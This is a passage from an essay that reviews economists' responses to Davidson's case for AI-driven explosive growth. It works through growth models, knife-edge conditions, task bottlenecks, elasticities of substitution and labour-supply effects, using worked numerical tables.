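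Natural resources slow this kind of growth but needn't stop it. Trammell and Korinek put resources' share of income below 5%. If that share stays fixed at 5% while machines take over everything else, and technology keeps improving at a constant rate g, output grows at 20 times g. Today, with capital earning about a third of income, the multiple is about 1.5. If resources become a bottleneck, and output can't rise much unless people find ways to use less energy or material, growth could slow down even under full automation, though Trammell and Korinek expected a substantial period of acceleration first.

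### When people still do part of it

Full automation makes the result almost independent of the parameters. With partial automation, the parameters decide. In a Cobb-Douglas economy, capital has an exponent α in production and an exponent β in research, and people contribute the rest:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

new ideas = A^φ × K^β × R^λ

Assume that population is constant and that people invest a fixed share of output. Capital then rises in proportion to output, and the production equation makes K proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). Putting this into the idea equation makes technology growth proportional to A raised to the power β ÷ (1−α) − (1−φ). Growth accelerates if this exponent is positive, that is, if

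β ÷ (1−α) > 1−φ

When φ is −2, the right-hand side is 3. The left-hand side depends on how much capital contributes, which economists infer from capital's share of income. The table assumes this share is the same in production and research.

| Capital's share | β ÷ (1−α) | Does growth accelerate? |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.67 | No |
| 60% | 1.5 | No |
| 75% | 3 | At the threshold |
| 90% | 9 | Yes |

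Davidson put capital's share of income at about 40%, up about 5% over the previous 20 years. Even if that means five percentage points, the share would take 140 years to reach 75% at that rate. Davidson thought it might cross the threshold by the end of the century, which would require automation to speed up considerably. The table also shows why φ stops mattering under full automation. As α approaches 1, the left-hand side of the condition grows without limit and eventually exceeds any value of 1−φ.

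A Cobb-Douglas function builds in a particular answer to how easily machines can replace people. Vollrath suggested that Davidson look at older work by the economists Robert Solow and Olivier de La Grandville, who had studied what happens when this is easier. Economists measure it by the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 in the Cobb-Douglas case. Below 1, machines and workers are complements, and each is of limited use without the other. Above 1, enough machines can make up for almost any shortage of workers. Here is what 100 workers could produce with more and more machines, if both inputs have equal weight:

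| Machines | Output, elasticity ½ | Output, elasticity 1 | Output, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 198 | 1,000 | 3,025 |
| 1,000,000 | 200 | 10,000 | 255,025 |

With an elasticity of ½, output never exceeds 200 however many machines are added, but with an elasticity of 2 it rises without limit, and output per machine never falls below a quarter. Adding machines can then sustain growth without technical progress. Vollrath saw AI, perhaps in the form of robots, as a way to raise the elasticity enough for this to happen.

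Without improving technology, an elasticity above 1 sustains growth only if people also save enough. In the last column, 100 machines eventually add only about 25 units of output a year. If people save 20% of that, they build 5 new machines while 10 wear out. To keep growing, they would have to save more than 40% or improve their machines. Davidson treated an elasticity of 1 as the threshold, which is right for his purposes because technology improves in the models he used.

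Trammell and Korinek revised their survey in September 2025, and it has since appeared in the *Annual Review of Economics*. They conclude that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions, but automating research alone might not.

Even if machines automated research, people would still have to make the goods. If machines and workers remain complements in production, output is roughly proportional to technology times the number of workers (A × L), so with a constant population the capital available for research rises only in proportion to A. Research capital then outpaces the growing difficulty of research only if λ is greater than 1−φ. Bloom and colleagues' estimates put the ratio of λ to 1−φ at about a third. At that ratio, automating research raises long-run technology growth from a third of population growth to half of it, or from 0.33%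 to 0.5% a year if the population grows by 1% a year.

A burst of rapid progress could still come first. Trammell and Korinek calculated that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, Nvidia's chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The chips' combined computing capacity had been doubling about every ten months. Such a burst could also bring forward the automation of production, after which the acceleration would no longer depend on research alone.

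The ratio of a third may also be too low for machines. One estimate raises it to three fifths by adjusting for the fall in researchers' average ability as their numbers grew. AI would avoid that problem because a company can copy its best model. The ratio appears to be about 5 in semiconductors, if the industry owed nothing to progress elsewhere, and it also appears to exceed 1 in AI software. However, some experiments must be done in sequence, and inventors have less reason to invest if the next invention will soon make theirs obsolete. Trammell and Korinek did not settle the matter, and the wide range of estimates supports their caution.

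### How far the reviewers agreed

Vollrath thought Davidson's best argument for explosive growth was the use of AI in research. In the usual models, he explained, population growth limits the growth of ideas. If the stock of AI grew by 20% a year while the number of human researchers could grow by only 2%, using AI in research should raise productivity growth about tenfold. He added that this would be true even if ideas kept getting harder to find.

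The formula for steady growth confirms the factor of ten, since *g* is proportional to *n*, but the resulting growth rate depends heavily on the starting point. If the ratio of λ to 1−φ is a third, a 2% annual increase in researchers supports technology growth of 0.7%, and a 20% annual increase in AI supports 6.7%. That would be far outside modern experience but still well short of 30%. For growth to rise further, the AI stock would have to grow faster and faster, which happens in Davidson's argument because more output pays for more machines, whereas Vollrath assumed a rate of 20%.

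Vollrath partly accepted that feedback too. When Davidson suggested that AI-controlled robots might eventually make output equal to A × K, Vollrath replied that this was probably right, though he doubted that people would keep wanting more robots.

Gaggl considered models like Charles Jones's the most plausible explanation of past growth, including the change from the Malthusian era to steady growth, and thought it would be straightforward to get explosive growth by adding AI to them. He compared research to fishing in a pond that holds a large but finite number of ideas. AI might fully replace people at fishing while people were still needed to make things. If AI kept catching ideas at a high, constant rate, growth could certainly exceed 2%. He didn't know whether it would exceed 30%, but saw no reason to rule it out.

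In Gaggl's example, machines do the research and people do the production, which is the case Trammell and Korinek found ambiguous. He assumes that AI keeps finding ideas at a high rate, but whether it can is the hardest question. The supply of ideas in his example is also finite, so growth must eventually end however well the machines search. He was more doubtful about how long explosive growth could last than about whether it could happen.

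Korinek also took super-exponential growth seriously, and suggested that Davidson state the condition for it in terms of all accumulable inputs. He thought that calling advanced AI a form of labour might be tenuous, and the more general condition holds whether one calls AI labour or capital. He also thought that growth models could help to predict transformative AI mainly by drawing attention to whether the economy was approaching increasing returns.

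So far there is little sign of an AI-driven take-off. In their revised survey, Trammell and Korinek reported that capital and labour were still complements and that the growth rate was not rising. The economist William Nordhaus had tested for early signs of a take-off, and updating his tests to 2025 did not change his negative result. However, Trammell and Korinek pointed out that if automated research caused the take-off, economic statistics would give almost no warning. That is a fair implication of the theory, but it also means that ordinary growth figures can hardly count as evidence against the theory before a take-off happens.

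### Is steady growth a coincidence?

The reviewers were less convinced by Davidson's second theoretical argument. He claimed that most models in which growth comes from within the economy give exponential growth only if some parameter has one exact value, which is called a knife-edge condition. He argued that if theory gives no good reason to expect exactly steady growth, economists should be more open to growth that speeds up or slows down.

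Romer's 1990 model, for example, sets φ equal to 1 in the idea equation, so that a constant number of researchers produces constant growth. With φ below 1, growth slows towards zero, and with φ above 1, technology becomes infinite on a definite date. Davidson saw no reason why the benefit of better tools should exactly offset the loss of easy discoveries. He compared this assumption to expecting an even tennis match between a player with a broken arm and one with a broken leg. Older models that rely on capital also depend on extra machines producing exactly constant returns, and Solow wrote that one "would have to believe in the tooth fairy" to expect such luck.

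In *Beyond the Linearity Critique* (2007), Growiec had proved a general version of the claim, showing that steady exponential growth always requires some knife-edge condition and that adding more complicated equations to a model does not remove it. Growiec (2010) traced this result through earlier work by Charles Jones and others, and concluded that the requirement comes from the assumption of exponential growth itself.

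However, Growiec wrote in the 2007 paper that this was not a reason to reject such models. His 2010 paper, *Knife-edge conditions in the modeling of long-run growth regularities*, extended the result to any growth path that must follow a given formula, such as a logistic curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. A precise prediction of any shape therefore has the same weakness. Davidson could still reply that "faster" and "slower" are broad categories, while "exactly steady" is a single path. He acknowledged that the proofs don't show that every knife-edge condition is implausible, and credited Growiec with helping him see why.

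The knife-edge argument also has a practical difficulty, because growth changes only slowly when φ is slightly above or below 1. In an economy with a constant number of researchers and 2% growth today, a φ of 0.9 would lower growth to about 1.7% in 80 years. A φ of 1.1 would raise it to about 2.4%, and output would become infinite only after 500 years. Over the period that Davidson's report covers, both would look much like steady growth. The argument therefore matters for this century only if φ is far from 1. Bloom and colleagues' figure of −2 is far enough to reduce growth to 0.3% within 80 years, again with a constant number of researchers. But that conclusion comes from the measured value of φ, not from the knife-edge argument, and it points towards stagnation rather than explosive growth.

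Korinek replied that any theory that predicts something must restrict how the world can behave, and that each restriction can be called a knife-edge condition. Newtonian physics, for example, restricts the data very severely. He wrote that restrictions should be judged by whether they are plausible and fit the evidence, and he thought Davidson's draft was reasonably balanced on that. Romer's model does badly by this standard because, with φ at 1, the large rise in the number of researchers during the twentieth century should have raised growth, and it didn't.

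Vollrath agreed that the early models had this flaw but doubted that anyone still based research on them. He argued that semi-endogenous models avoid it because they don't need φ to have a particular value. He also rejected Davidson's description of exponential population growth as their knife-edge condition, because the models link productivity growth to growth in the number of researchers whether or not that number grows exponentially. If population growth slows, productivity growth should slow with it, which so far fits the evidence.

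Davidson and Vollrath disagree less than they appear to. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy already called the population condition much less problematic than the others, and preferred semi-endogenous models partly for that reason. He and Vollrath both expected growth to slow as population growth slows, unless AI changed the relationship. Vollrath is right that the knife-edge objection does little to undermine the theory economists use. Without that objection, Davidson loses a reason to think steady growth is fragile, but his case for explosive growth doesn't depend on it.

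Davidson also examined a model, published by Pietro Peretto in 2020, that was meant to produce steady growth without a knife-edge condition. In the model, investment in better technology has increasing returns and would make growth explode, but high profits attract new firms, which spread research spending more thinly and bring growth back to a constant rate. Growiec suspected a hidden knife-edge. Davidson thought it might lie in the assumption that a firm's fixed costs rise in exact proportion to its technology, and Peretto confirmed that growth would not be exponential if those costs rose a little more slowly. The model also implies that output would become infinite if a government banned new firms, which is hard to believe. Still, Davidson concluded that market incentives might hold growth steady in ways economists don't yet understand. He thought there was about a 25% chance that income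 per head in the leading economies would keep growing at around 2% until 2100, even with slower population growth.

### What newer models change

The revised survey adds a route to full automation that doesn't depend on a sudden breakthrough in AI. Trammell and Korinek considered an economy in which a robot able to do any job is possible but too expensive to be worth building. Ordinary progress raises wages every year, while the price of the robot stays the same. Eventually the robot becomes the better investment, and people can then expand the workforce by building more robots.

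By Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, the American economy has about $424,000 of capital per worker. If capital earns a third of income, a robot that could do an average worker's job would be worth buying at up to about $850,000, assuming it lasted as long as other equipment. The obstacle today is that nobody sells such a robot. Trammell and Korinek inferred that rapid growth will probably come at some point, whether or not current data suggest it is close. Their inference is persuasive if robots can learn every job, but it doesn't establish when rapid growth would come.

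Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues (2026) also modelled the years up to 2030 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute. In their model, AI automates a growing share of cognitive work while the workers it displaces look for jobs in other occupations. In the most modest of their three scenarios, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030. This suggests that an economy can automate a good deal of work without coming near the conditions for explosive growth.

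Growiec's recent models raise a more basic doubt about Y = AK. He divides production into hardware (human muscle and machines), which performs physical actions, and software (human thought and computer programs), which supplies the instructions. Every process needs both, so they are complements. In his view, a new technology is a better set of instructions and therefore improves only the software.

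Suppose AI can replace all human thought and robots all human muscle. Software then improves with every discovery, but it still needs computers and robots to run on, and these become the scarce input. Here is the same arithmetic as before, with an elasticity of ½ between hardware and software, 20% saving and 10% depreciation:

| Effective software per machine | Output per machine | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
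| 1 | 1 | 10% |
| 9 | 1.8 | 26% |
| 99 | 1.98 | 29.6% |
| Unlimited | 2 | 30% |

Growth rises at first and then levels off, however good the software becomes. The 30% ceiling depends on the round numbers used in this example, and if people saved 10% instead of 20%, it would be 10%. Growiec found that growth under full automation likewise settles at a constant rate, set by how quickly the economy can accumulate computing power. Growth becomes explosive only if technical progress also improves the hardware, so that each machine physically does more.

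His estimates suggest that the American economy was far from full automation before the recent advances in AI. Between 1968 and 2019, human cognitive work contributed 1.13 of the 2.71 percentage points of annual growth, more than any other input, and digital software contributed 0.75. The elasticity of substitution between the two was only 0.36, which makes them strong complements, whereas full automation in his sense requires an elasticity above 1. Some of his results for partial automation are more favourable to growth than Davidson's, but they assume a φ of zero or more, while the estimate from American data is −2.

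Growiec's result narrows the claim that full automation leads to explosive growth. In Davidson's equation, every improvement in technology raises the output of every machine, but in Growiec's models a better program does not by itself help a robot build another robot faster. Trammell and Korinek expected research to shift toward making machines reproduce faster once workers no longer held back production, because such machines would then be the most valuable thing to invent. Whether growth keeps accelerating after full automation therefore depends on how far engineers can keep reducing the time and materials machines need to build more machines.

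## Tasks that resist automation

Benjamin Jones doubted that AI would achieve full automation. His review drew on his earlier paper with Aghion and Charles Jones. The three had accepted that growth could explode if AI took over every task in both production and research. But if some tasks still needed people, those tasks could hold back all the others. As automation improves, automated products become cheap, and people spend a growing share of their income on whatever remains slow and expensive to produce. Growth then depends on how fast the production of those remaining things improves.

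Economists call the limit that these tasks place on growth the Baumol effect, or a bottleneck. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* makes this argument, and even people who take explosive growth seriously respect it. In The Unjournal's public evaluations of the paper, Trammell called it the best economics paper published so far on its subject.

### Corn, computing and travel

Jones gave examples of technologies that had improved enormously without raising overall growth much. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single combine. Machines like that made food so cheap that farming fell from about half of GDP to a couple of percent. A combine ten times as fast would hardly raise GDP today, because people already spend so little on corn.

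Computing has improved even faster. The number of calculations a dollar buys has grown by more than 30% a year, the rate Davidson called explosive for the whole economy. American productivity growth has, if anything, slowed over the same period. People still want electricity, quick trips across town, window repairs and treatment for broken legs, and computers have not made these much cheaper.

Later data support most of this. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, found that the share of American business income going to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom and has since fallen to 3.0%, although a chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Still, computing's share has shrunk far less than farming's did. Benjamin Jones and Liu (2022), in *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical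 Change*, explained why. Better computers reduce spending on the tasks they already do, but computers also keep taking over new tasks, which increases spending on them. Farm machinery had no new tasks to take over once farming was mechanised, and AI may resemble computers more than farm machinery in this respect.

If software replaced every driver, a city could have as many self-driving cars as it could build. But ten times as many cars would not get anyone to work ten times as fast, and the extra traffic might slow everybody down. Jones concluded that automating every task might not be enough for explosive growth, because for many services more machines do not produce much more of what people want. This directly challenges the equation Y = A × K, in which doubling the number of machines always doubles output.

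His objection is only partly successful. A passenger who no longer has to drive can work or sleep on the way, so automation improves the trip even if it is no faster, and an economy with plenty of machines can produce more of other things. But he is right that building more ordinary cars, however many, doesn't create a faster form of travel. Someone has to invent one, so this part of his objection depends on whether AI can speed up research.

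### Fifty percent or fourfold

The bottleneck argument has a standard mathematical form. Economists divide all production into tasks and combine them like this:

Y = (a₁Y₁^ρ + a₂Y₂^ρ + … + aₙYₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y₁ is the amount done of task 1, a₁ is that task's weight, and so on for the others. The exponent ρ equals (σ − 1) ÷ σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. For each single task,

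amount done = (machines × their productivity) + (workers × their productivity)

Machines can therefore replace workers completely within a task, but one task is a poor replacement for another. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so if AI performs a task in unlimited quantity, that task's term shrinks to zero. The other terms remain, so output stays finite. If nobody performs some task, its term becomes infinite and output falls to zero.

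During the review, Jones mentioned a calculation he had recently done for another paper. He assumed that AI performed half of the tasks in the economy and was infinitely productive at them. With "the usual bottleneck parameter", he wrote, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson repeated the calculation with a ρ of −½ (an elasticity of substitution of ⅔), which he understood to be standard, and found that output would quadruple.

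Davidson's result is easy to check. Give the two halves of the economy a weight of ½ each and let each produce 1 at the start. Output is (½ + ½)^(−2), which is 1. When one half becomes infinitely productive, its term disappears, and output is (½)^(−2), or 4. Jones and Tonetti derived the general formula. If the tasks that AI takes over account for a share *s* of spending beforehand, then

new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1−s))^(σ ÷ (1−σ))

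If *s* is ½, Jones's 50% figure requires 2^(σ/(1−σ)) = 1.5. The exponent is then 0.585, so σ is about 0.37.

Jones's review does not include his calculation or mention an elasticity of 0.37. His later papers suggest a simpler explanation. Jones and Liu called an elasticity of ½ typical of the literature. Using it, and assuming that capital earns 40% of income, they found that income per person would rise by 6.5% if a tenth of the tasks already done by machines became infinitely productive. The same formula gives exactly 50% if *all* the tasks done by machines become infinitely productive and capital earns a third of income. Machines can do half of all tasks and still earn only a third of income, because they do their tasks cheaply. In a 2025 paper on research, Jones used this combination (half of the tasks, a third of the spending and an elasticity of ½) as his main example.

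If that is how Jones got his figure, he and Davidson used the same formula, but Davidson's half of the economy accounted for half of all spending and Jones's for a third.

Both calculations also leave out the workers whose tasks AI takes over, who are then free to do something else. If half the workforce moves to the remaining half of the tasks and is equally good at them, twice as many people do the tasks that limit output. Output then doubles again, and Davidson's fourfold gain becomes eightfold. In the formula, the exponent changes from σ ÷ (1−σ) to 1 ÷ (1−σ).

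| Share of spending on the tasks AI takes over | Elasticity between tasks | New output if freed workers and money stay idle | New output if they all move |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⅓ | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| ½ | 0.37 | 1.5 | 3 |
| ½ | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| ½ | ⅔ | 4 | 8 |

When half the workforce can move freely, output at least doubles even if the elasticity is zero, so no elasticity would produce a rise of only 50%. With an elasticity of ½, which Jones seems to prefer, free movement gives Davidson's fourfold gain. The last column is too optimistic, though, because it assumes that a programmer who loses her job can immediately become as good a nurse or electrician as those already working.

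The evidence on elasticities favours Jones. Jones and Tonetti cite a survey of earlier estimates that average 0.3, and newer studies that estimate 0.4 to 0.5 or 0.5 to 0.7. These studies measure how easily firms replace workers with capital. Firms do that partly by reassigning tasks, so the elasticity between tasks should be lower, and Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. Davidson's ⅔ is near the top of the range. But all these estimates come from fairly modest changes in prices and wages. If half of an economy's tasks became almost free, which has never been observed, people might find substitutes they have had no reason to look for.

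### Growth before the bottleneck

Davidson accepted that bottlenecks would eventually slow growth, but expected large gains first. He imagined AI systems that could learn as well as the best humans and study all the material online. They could become experts in medicine, law, teaching or business, and companies could run as many copies as they liked. They could also talk a plumber or a factory worker through a difficult job, or direct robots to do it. Davidson took the wide wage gap between skilled and unskilled people as a sign that first-rate thinking is scarce and that the economy would gain a lot from more of it.

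Jones replied that he saw no reason for a delay. Prices fall when quantities rise, or else the extra services would go unsold. The task equation shows how far each of them was right. Here AI does half of the tasks, the elasticity is Davidson's ⅔, and other workers stay where they are:

| Productivity of AI's tasks | Total output | Share of spending on AI's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.37 | 41% |
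| 4 | 1.78 | 33% |
| 10 | 2.31 | 24% |
| 100 | 3.31 | 9% |
| Infinite | 4 | 0% |

As Jones expected, prices fall, and the share of spending falls from the first improvement onwards. Output still more than doubles by the time AI is ten times as productive, and most of the gain comes early.

Whether that rise counts as explosive growth depends on how long it takes. A fourfold increase over a little more than five years is growth of 30% a year. Over 20 years, it averages about 7% a year, and a 50% increase over 20 years averages only 2%. Davidson acknowledged this by making his claim conditional on AI developing quickly.

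He also replied that AI would move on to other tasks. Once people had all the legal advice and entertainment they wanted, AI systems could turn to things people still valued. The systems might design robots for construction work or look for ways to extend life by centuries, for which people would presumably pay a great deal.

There is good historical evidence that automating new tasks matters for growth. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already used, at least 87% of later productivity growth would have disappeared. Improving machines for a fixed set of tasks soon runs into a bottleneck, so most growth came from automating more tasks. The estimate depends heavily on how many tasks businesses automated, which nobody has recorded. Jones and Tonetti instead asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to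 list each industry's tasks and judge, decade by decade, which ones machines performed. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the estimated gap between how fast machines and people improved falls from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

Jones and Liu worked out how fast an economy grows when automation keeps spreading in this way. In the steady version of their model, machines take over a constant fraction *q* of the remaining human tasks each year, people concentrate on what is left, and income per person grows at the rate

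g = q ÷ (1−σ)

With an elasticity of ½, automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year gives 2% growth. Growth of 30% would require automating about 15% of the remaining tasks each year, which would leave people doing about a fifth of their current tasks after a decade. By Jones and Tonetti's measure, American businesses have automated 1.7% of their remaining tasks a year since 1950, and the computer industry has automated 4.2% a year since 1987. Explosive growth would therefore need automation at about nine times the historical rate for American businesses, sustained for years, which would be difficult but is possible in the model.

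Some tasks may never yield. Jones and Tonetti suggest a few that people will probably keep for decades: helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring an old building, running a kindergarten class. If such tasks account for 5% of spending and machines become infinitely good at everything else, output reaches a ceiling. How high it is depends almost entirely on the elasticity:

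| Elasticity between tasks | Highest possible output | Years of 30% growth needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.6 times today's | 5 |
| 0.5 | 20 times | 11 |
| ⅔ | 400 times | 23 |

These figures leave out any gain from people moving to the remaining tasks. Jones wrote that even minor bottlenecks would severely limit how much AI could raise growth. At an elasticity of 0.3, that seems right. At 0.5, an economy that never automates the last 5% of its tasks could still grow explosively for a decade, which is about as long as he thought such growth might plausibly last. A permanent bottleneck is therefore a strong argument against growth that explodes without limit, but a much weaker one against a short burst.

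### Research that has to wait for results

AI could also raise growth by speeding up research, since new inventions can remove bottlenecks that more machines cannot. Jones was sceptical here too, because science needs facts as well as ideas. Any set of observations is compatible with infinitely many theories, and collecting new observations to choose between them takes time. If an AI system needed a bigger Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, to test its theories, it would have to wait years for it, just as human scientists would.

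At the end of his review he proposed listing the research activities that a scalable intelligence could take over. Four years later he built a model around that question. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a collection of tasks, some done by people and some by machines, with a laboratory dividing its budget among them to make the fastest progress. He took ½ as the typical elasticity between research tasks, based on estimates that he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor had made for hundreds of scientific and technical fields. In his main example machines already do half of the tasks and account for a third of the spending. He then supposed that the machines became infinitely good. His formula gives these limits:

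| Share of people's research tasks that AI takes over | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

How many tasks AI takes over matters much more than how well it does them. Jones defined transformative AI as AI that speeds up progress tenfold. By his figures, that requires AI to do more than half of what human researchers now do, however capable it is. Once AI does 80% of that work, machines only ten times as productive as today's are enough.

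This position is milder than the one he took in 2021, when he stressed how little it would take to spoil AI's effect on growth. He now allows for a huge acceleration in a field where people still do a tenth of the work. But he also gives several reasons why the table might overstate the speed-up. It includes all laboratory equipment, such as microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators, among the things AI could improve. If AI can do only half of the machines' tasks and none of the people's, the maximum speed-up falls from 2.25 to 1.44 times. Progress also tends to slow again as ideas become harder to find. Finally, he describes a "double bottleneck", in which the slowest fields hold back growth a second time because the economy combines the results of many fields.

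The elasticity of ½ is less certain than the neat results suggest. Jones and Ahmadpoor estimated it from differences between people in research teams, and a shortage of good colleagues may not have the same effect as a shortage of good machines. One economist supported the estimate with an example from his own work. A computer can take a minute to invert a large matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economists' understanding of the economy has not improved nearly as fast. An economist still has to choose a question, find data and decide what the answer means.

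Some fields depend on experiments more than others. Jones expected very capable AI to multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics and software design, where thinking is nearly all of the work, but only modestly in drug development or particle physics. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, also found uneven benefits, and they contrast biology, which has plenty of data for AI to learn from, with physics, which has few unexplained results to work on. Within a project, tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, help greatly with design, while AI's help in finding good questions is subtler.

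Experiments are a better example of a bottleneck than most office work, because more intelligence doesn't make cells divide faster. Laboratories could run many more experiments at once if AI and robots made them cheap, and better theories could reduce the number they need. Neither would help much when each experiment depends on the result of the one before, or when doctors have to wait five years to see whether a drug has harmed anyone.

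### Since the review

In 2021 Jones wrote that machine learning did not seem anywhere close to taking over general cognitive functions, and that AI would therefore need big advances of a different kind. That view is now outdated, because general-purpose AI systems built with machine learning write software, prove long-standing mathematical conjectures and do research that used to require specialists.

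This removes one of his reasons for thinking that a research boom was far away, but it leaves the bottleneck argument, which concerns what happens when machines are very good at some things and people still have to do the rest. He used harvesters and computers as examples because they were already far better than people at their own tasks. But the argument now has to rely more on physical work, experiments and other things that thinking cannot speed up. The recent proofs also fit his later view that AI would have its largest effect in fields like pure mathematics.

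Software is a harder case for his argument, because he also expected it to speed up. But as long as AI only writes the code, the rest of the work can still delay the finished product.

Suppose that writing code accounts for a third of the cost of releasing a program, that the elasticity is ½, and that AI makes programmers three times as productive at coding. If they divide their time as before, the task equation gives only 29% more releases, and even infinite productivity at coding would give 50% more. If they spent the saved time on the rest of the work, that limit would rise to 125%.

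Davidson could reply that such a gap between coding and releases might be temporary. To release a product, people also have to decide what to build, check that it works and fix it when it doesn't. Most of this is mental work, and AI may learn to do it, in which case releases would catch up with coding. If the gap persisted even when AI could do all of that work, the bottleneck would have to lie elsewhere, and Jones's case would be much stronger.

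In similar work, Charles Jones compares the tasks of an economy to links in a chain, where the weak links limit the chain's strength. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that growth can accelerate only when machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links, which delays the large gains. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Conversable Economist's summary of the essay, notes that Jones still expects AI's abilities to keep growing very rapidly and calls it probably the most transformative technology of the modern era.

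Jones and Tonetti also simulated how long the delay might be. In their model, automation produces more ideas, which produce more automation, so growth accelerates in every case. They ran it with two sets of assumptions. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead behaves as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite around 2060, once machines have taken over the last weak links. They consider even this explosion notably slow and describe the numbers as preliminary.

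The other economists who reviewed Davidson's report would hardly have considered infinite income within 35 years slow. This result shows that a leading growth economist can make bottlenecks central to his model and still get explosive growth this century, provided that no task permanently resists automation.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) traced most of the disagreement between the two groups to weak links, using Jones and Tonetti's paper as his example. The speed of automation seems to matter just as much. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blogger's response to a talk by Charles Jones, reported that growth in the fastest scenario reaches 13% by 2040. He expected at least 30% by then, mainly because he thought automation would come earlier than Jones assumed. Jones and Tonetti based their fast case on the computer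 industry's record since 1987, and for most of that time computers could not do general mental work. Anyone who thinks AI will take over tasks faster than those computers did can accept Jones and Tonetti's model, including its weak links, and still expect an earlier explosion.

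## From productivity to measured output

Faster automation would raise productivity, meaning the amount an economy produces from given inputs. Davidson's forecast is about output, which also depends on how many inputs people supply and on what they want to buy. Vollrath thought Davidson neglected this difference. Most of the report's theory came from models of research, which explain productivity, while its conclusion was about gross world product. Economists can usually ignore the difference because productivity and output move together, but Vollrath doubted that they still would if productivity grew by 30% a year.

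Vollrath suggested that output might fall behind productivity because people might work less and might spend their money on things that hardly improve. Gaggl added that there may be a limit to how much anyone can consume. Any of these would make the economy grow less than Davidson's models predict. Korinek worried instead that output might explode in a part of the economy that gross world product leaves out, in which case the economy could grow as much as the models predict without the statistics showing it.

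### Working less as pay rises

People in rich countries work far fewer hours than their grandparents did, and Vollrath thought the most likely reason was that they could afford to. He asked what workers would do if productivity rose by 30% a year. Even if only a third of the gain reached wages, real pay would grow by 10% a year and double about every seven years. Someone who started work at 21 would earn almost four times as much by 35, before any promotion, and would have earned high returns on their savings. Vollrath saw no reason that person could not retire. Others might choose the 15-hour week that John Maynard Keynes had speculated about, or work for a year and go backpacking in Tibet.

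GWP would not grow at all if people cut their inputs as fast as productivity rose. Vollrath described a 30% rise cancelling a 30% fall, although a fall of 23% would be enough. But the fall would have to continue every year. At 23% a year, a 40-hour week shrinks to 11 hours after five years and to less than three after ten. A single large change in working habits cancels only a few years of growth, even if output falls in proportion to the hours people work:

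| Change in working life, starting at 21 | Labour compared with today | Years of 30% productivity growth cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 15 hours a week instead of 40 | 38% | 3.7 |
| Retirement at 35 instead of 65 | 32% | 4.4 |
| Both | 12% | 8.1 |

After that, further productivity growth would raise output again unless people kept cutting their hours towards zero. Vollrath also expected people to supply less capital. This claim is less convincing, at least at first, because anyone who wants to live on investments from age 35 has to save a lot beforehand.

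Davidson replied that if AI did much of the production as well as the research, people could work less without reducing the inputs. Vollrath first took him to mean an economy that needed neither labour nor capital, and thought this implausible for the next 50 to 100 years. Davidson explained that he meant replacing workers with robots, as in the equation Y = A × K. Vollrath accepted this for the long run, but thought that people with very productive robots might choose to own fewer of them, because one family can use only so many robot servants.

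Davidson suggested that the argument about hours had become an argument about demand, and Vollrath agreed. Demand here meant what people want, not the shortfalls in total spending that cause recessions. Shorter hours could hold back output while people still did much of the work. Once machines did that work, more free time would barely reduce output, and growth would depend on whether people wanted what the machines could make.

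### Spending on things that improve slowly

Two brands of shoes are close substitutes, but shoes and concerts are not, and most people want some of each. Vollrath thought that broad groups of products were generally complements, so people spend a smaller share of their income on whichever group becomes cheap.

He imagined that productivity grew by 50% a year in product A and by 10% in product B. Total growth is an average of the two rates, weighted by spending:

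total growth = A's share × 50% + B's share × 10%

The outcome depends on how A's share of spending changes. A's price falls by 27% a year relative to B's, because 1.1 ÷ 1.5 is 0.73. If the elasticity of substitution is ½, the ratio of spending on A to spending on B changes with the square root of the relative price, so it falls by about 14% a year. If people initially spend equal amounts on both, A's share falls to 17% after ten years. The table compares this case with two in which people substitute more readily.

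| Year | A's share, elasticity ½ | Total growth, elasticity ½ | Total growth, elasticity 1 | Total growth, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 32% | 23% | 30% | 43% |
| 10 | 17% | 17% | 30% | 48% |
| 20 | 4% | 12% | 30% | 50% |

When products A and B are complements, growth gradually falls towards the rate of the slower-improving product, B. The faster A improves, the sooner this happens. If A's productivity doubled every year and B's stayed the same, growth would start at 50% and fall to 3% within ten years.

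The mathematics is the same as for production tasks that resist automation, but here the cause is what customers want. A company can sometimes reorganise its work to avoid a slow task, but reorganising does not help when a customer wants to hear a live concert.

Vollrath's best evidence was the history of manufacturing. Factories have raised productivity much faster than service businesses, yet manufacturing's share of output has declined. When refrigerators became cheap, people still bought only one and spent the rest of their money on services such as holidays, surgery or classes.

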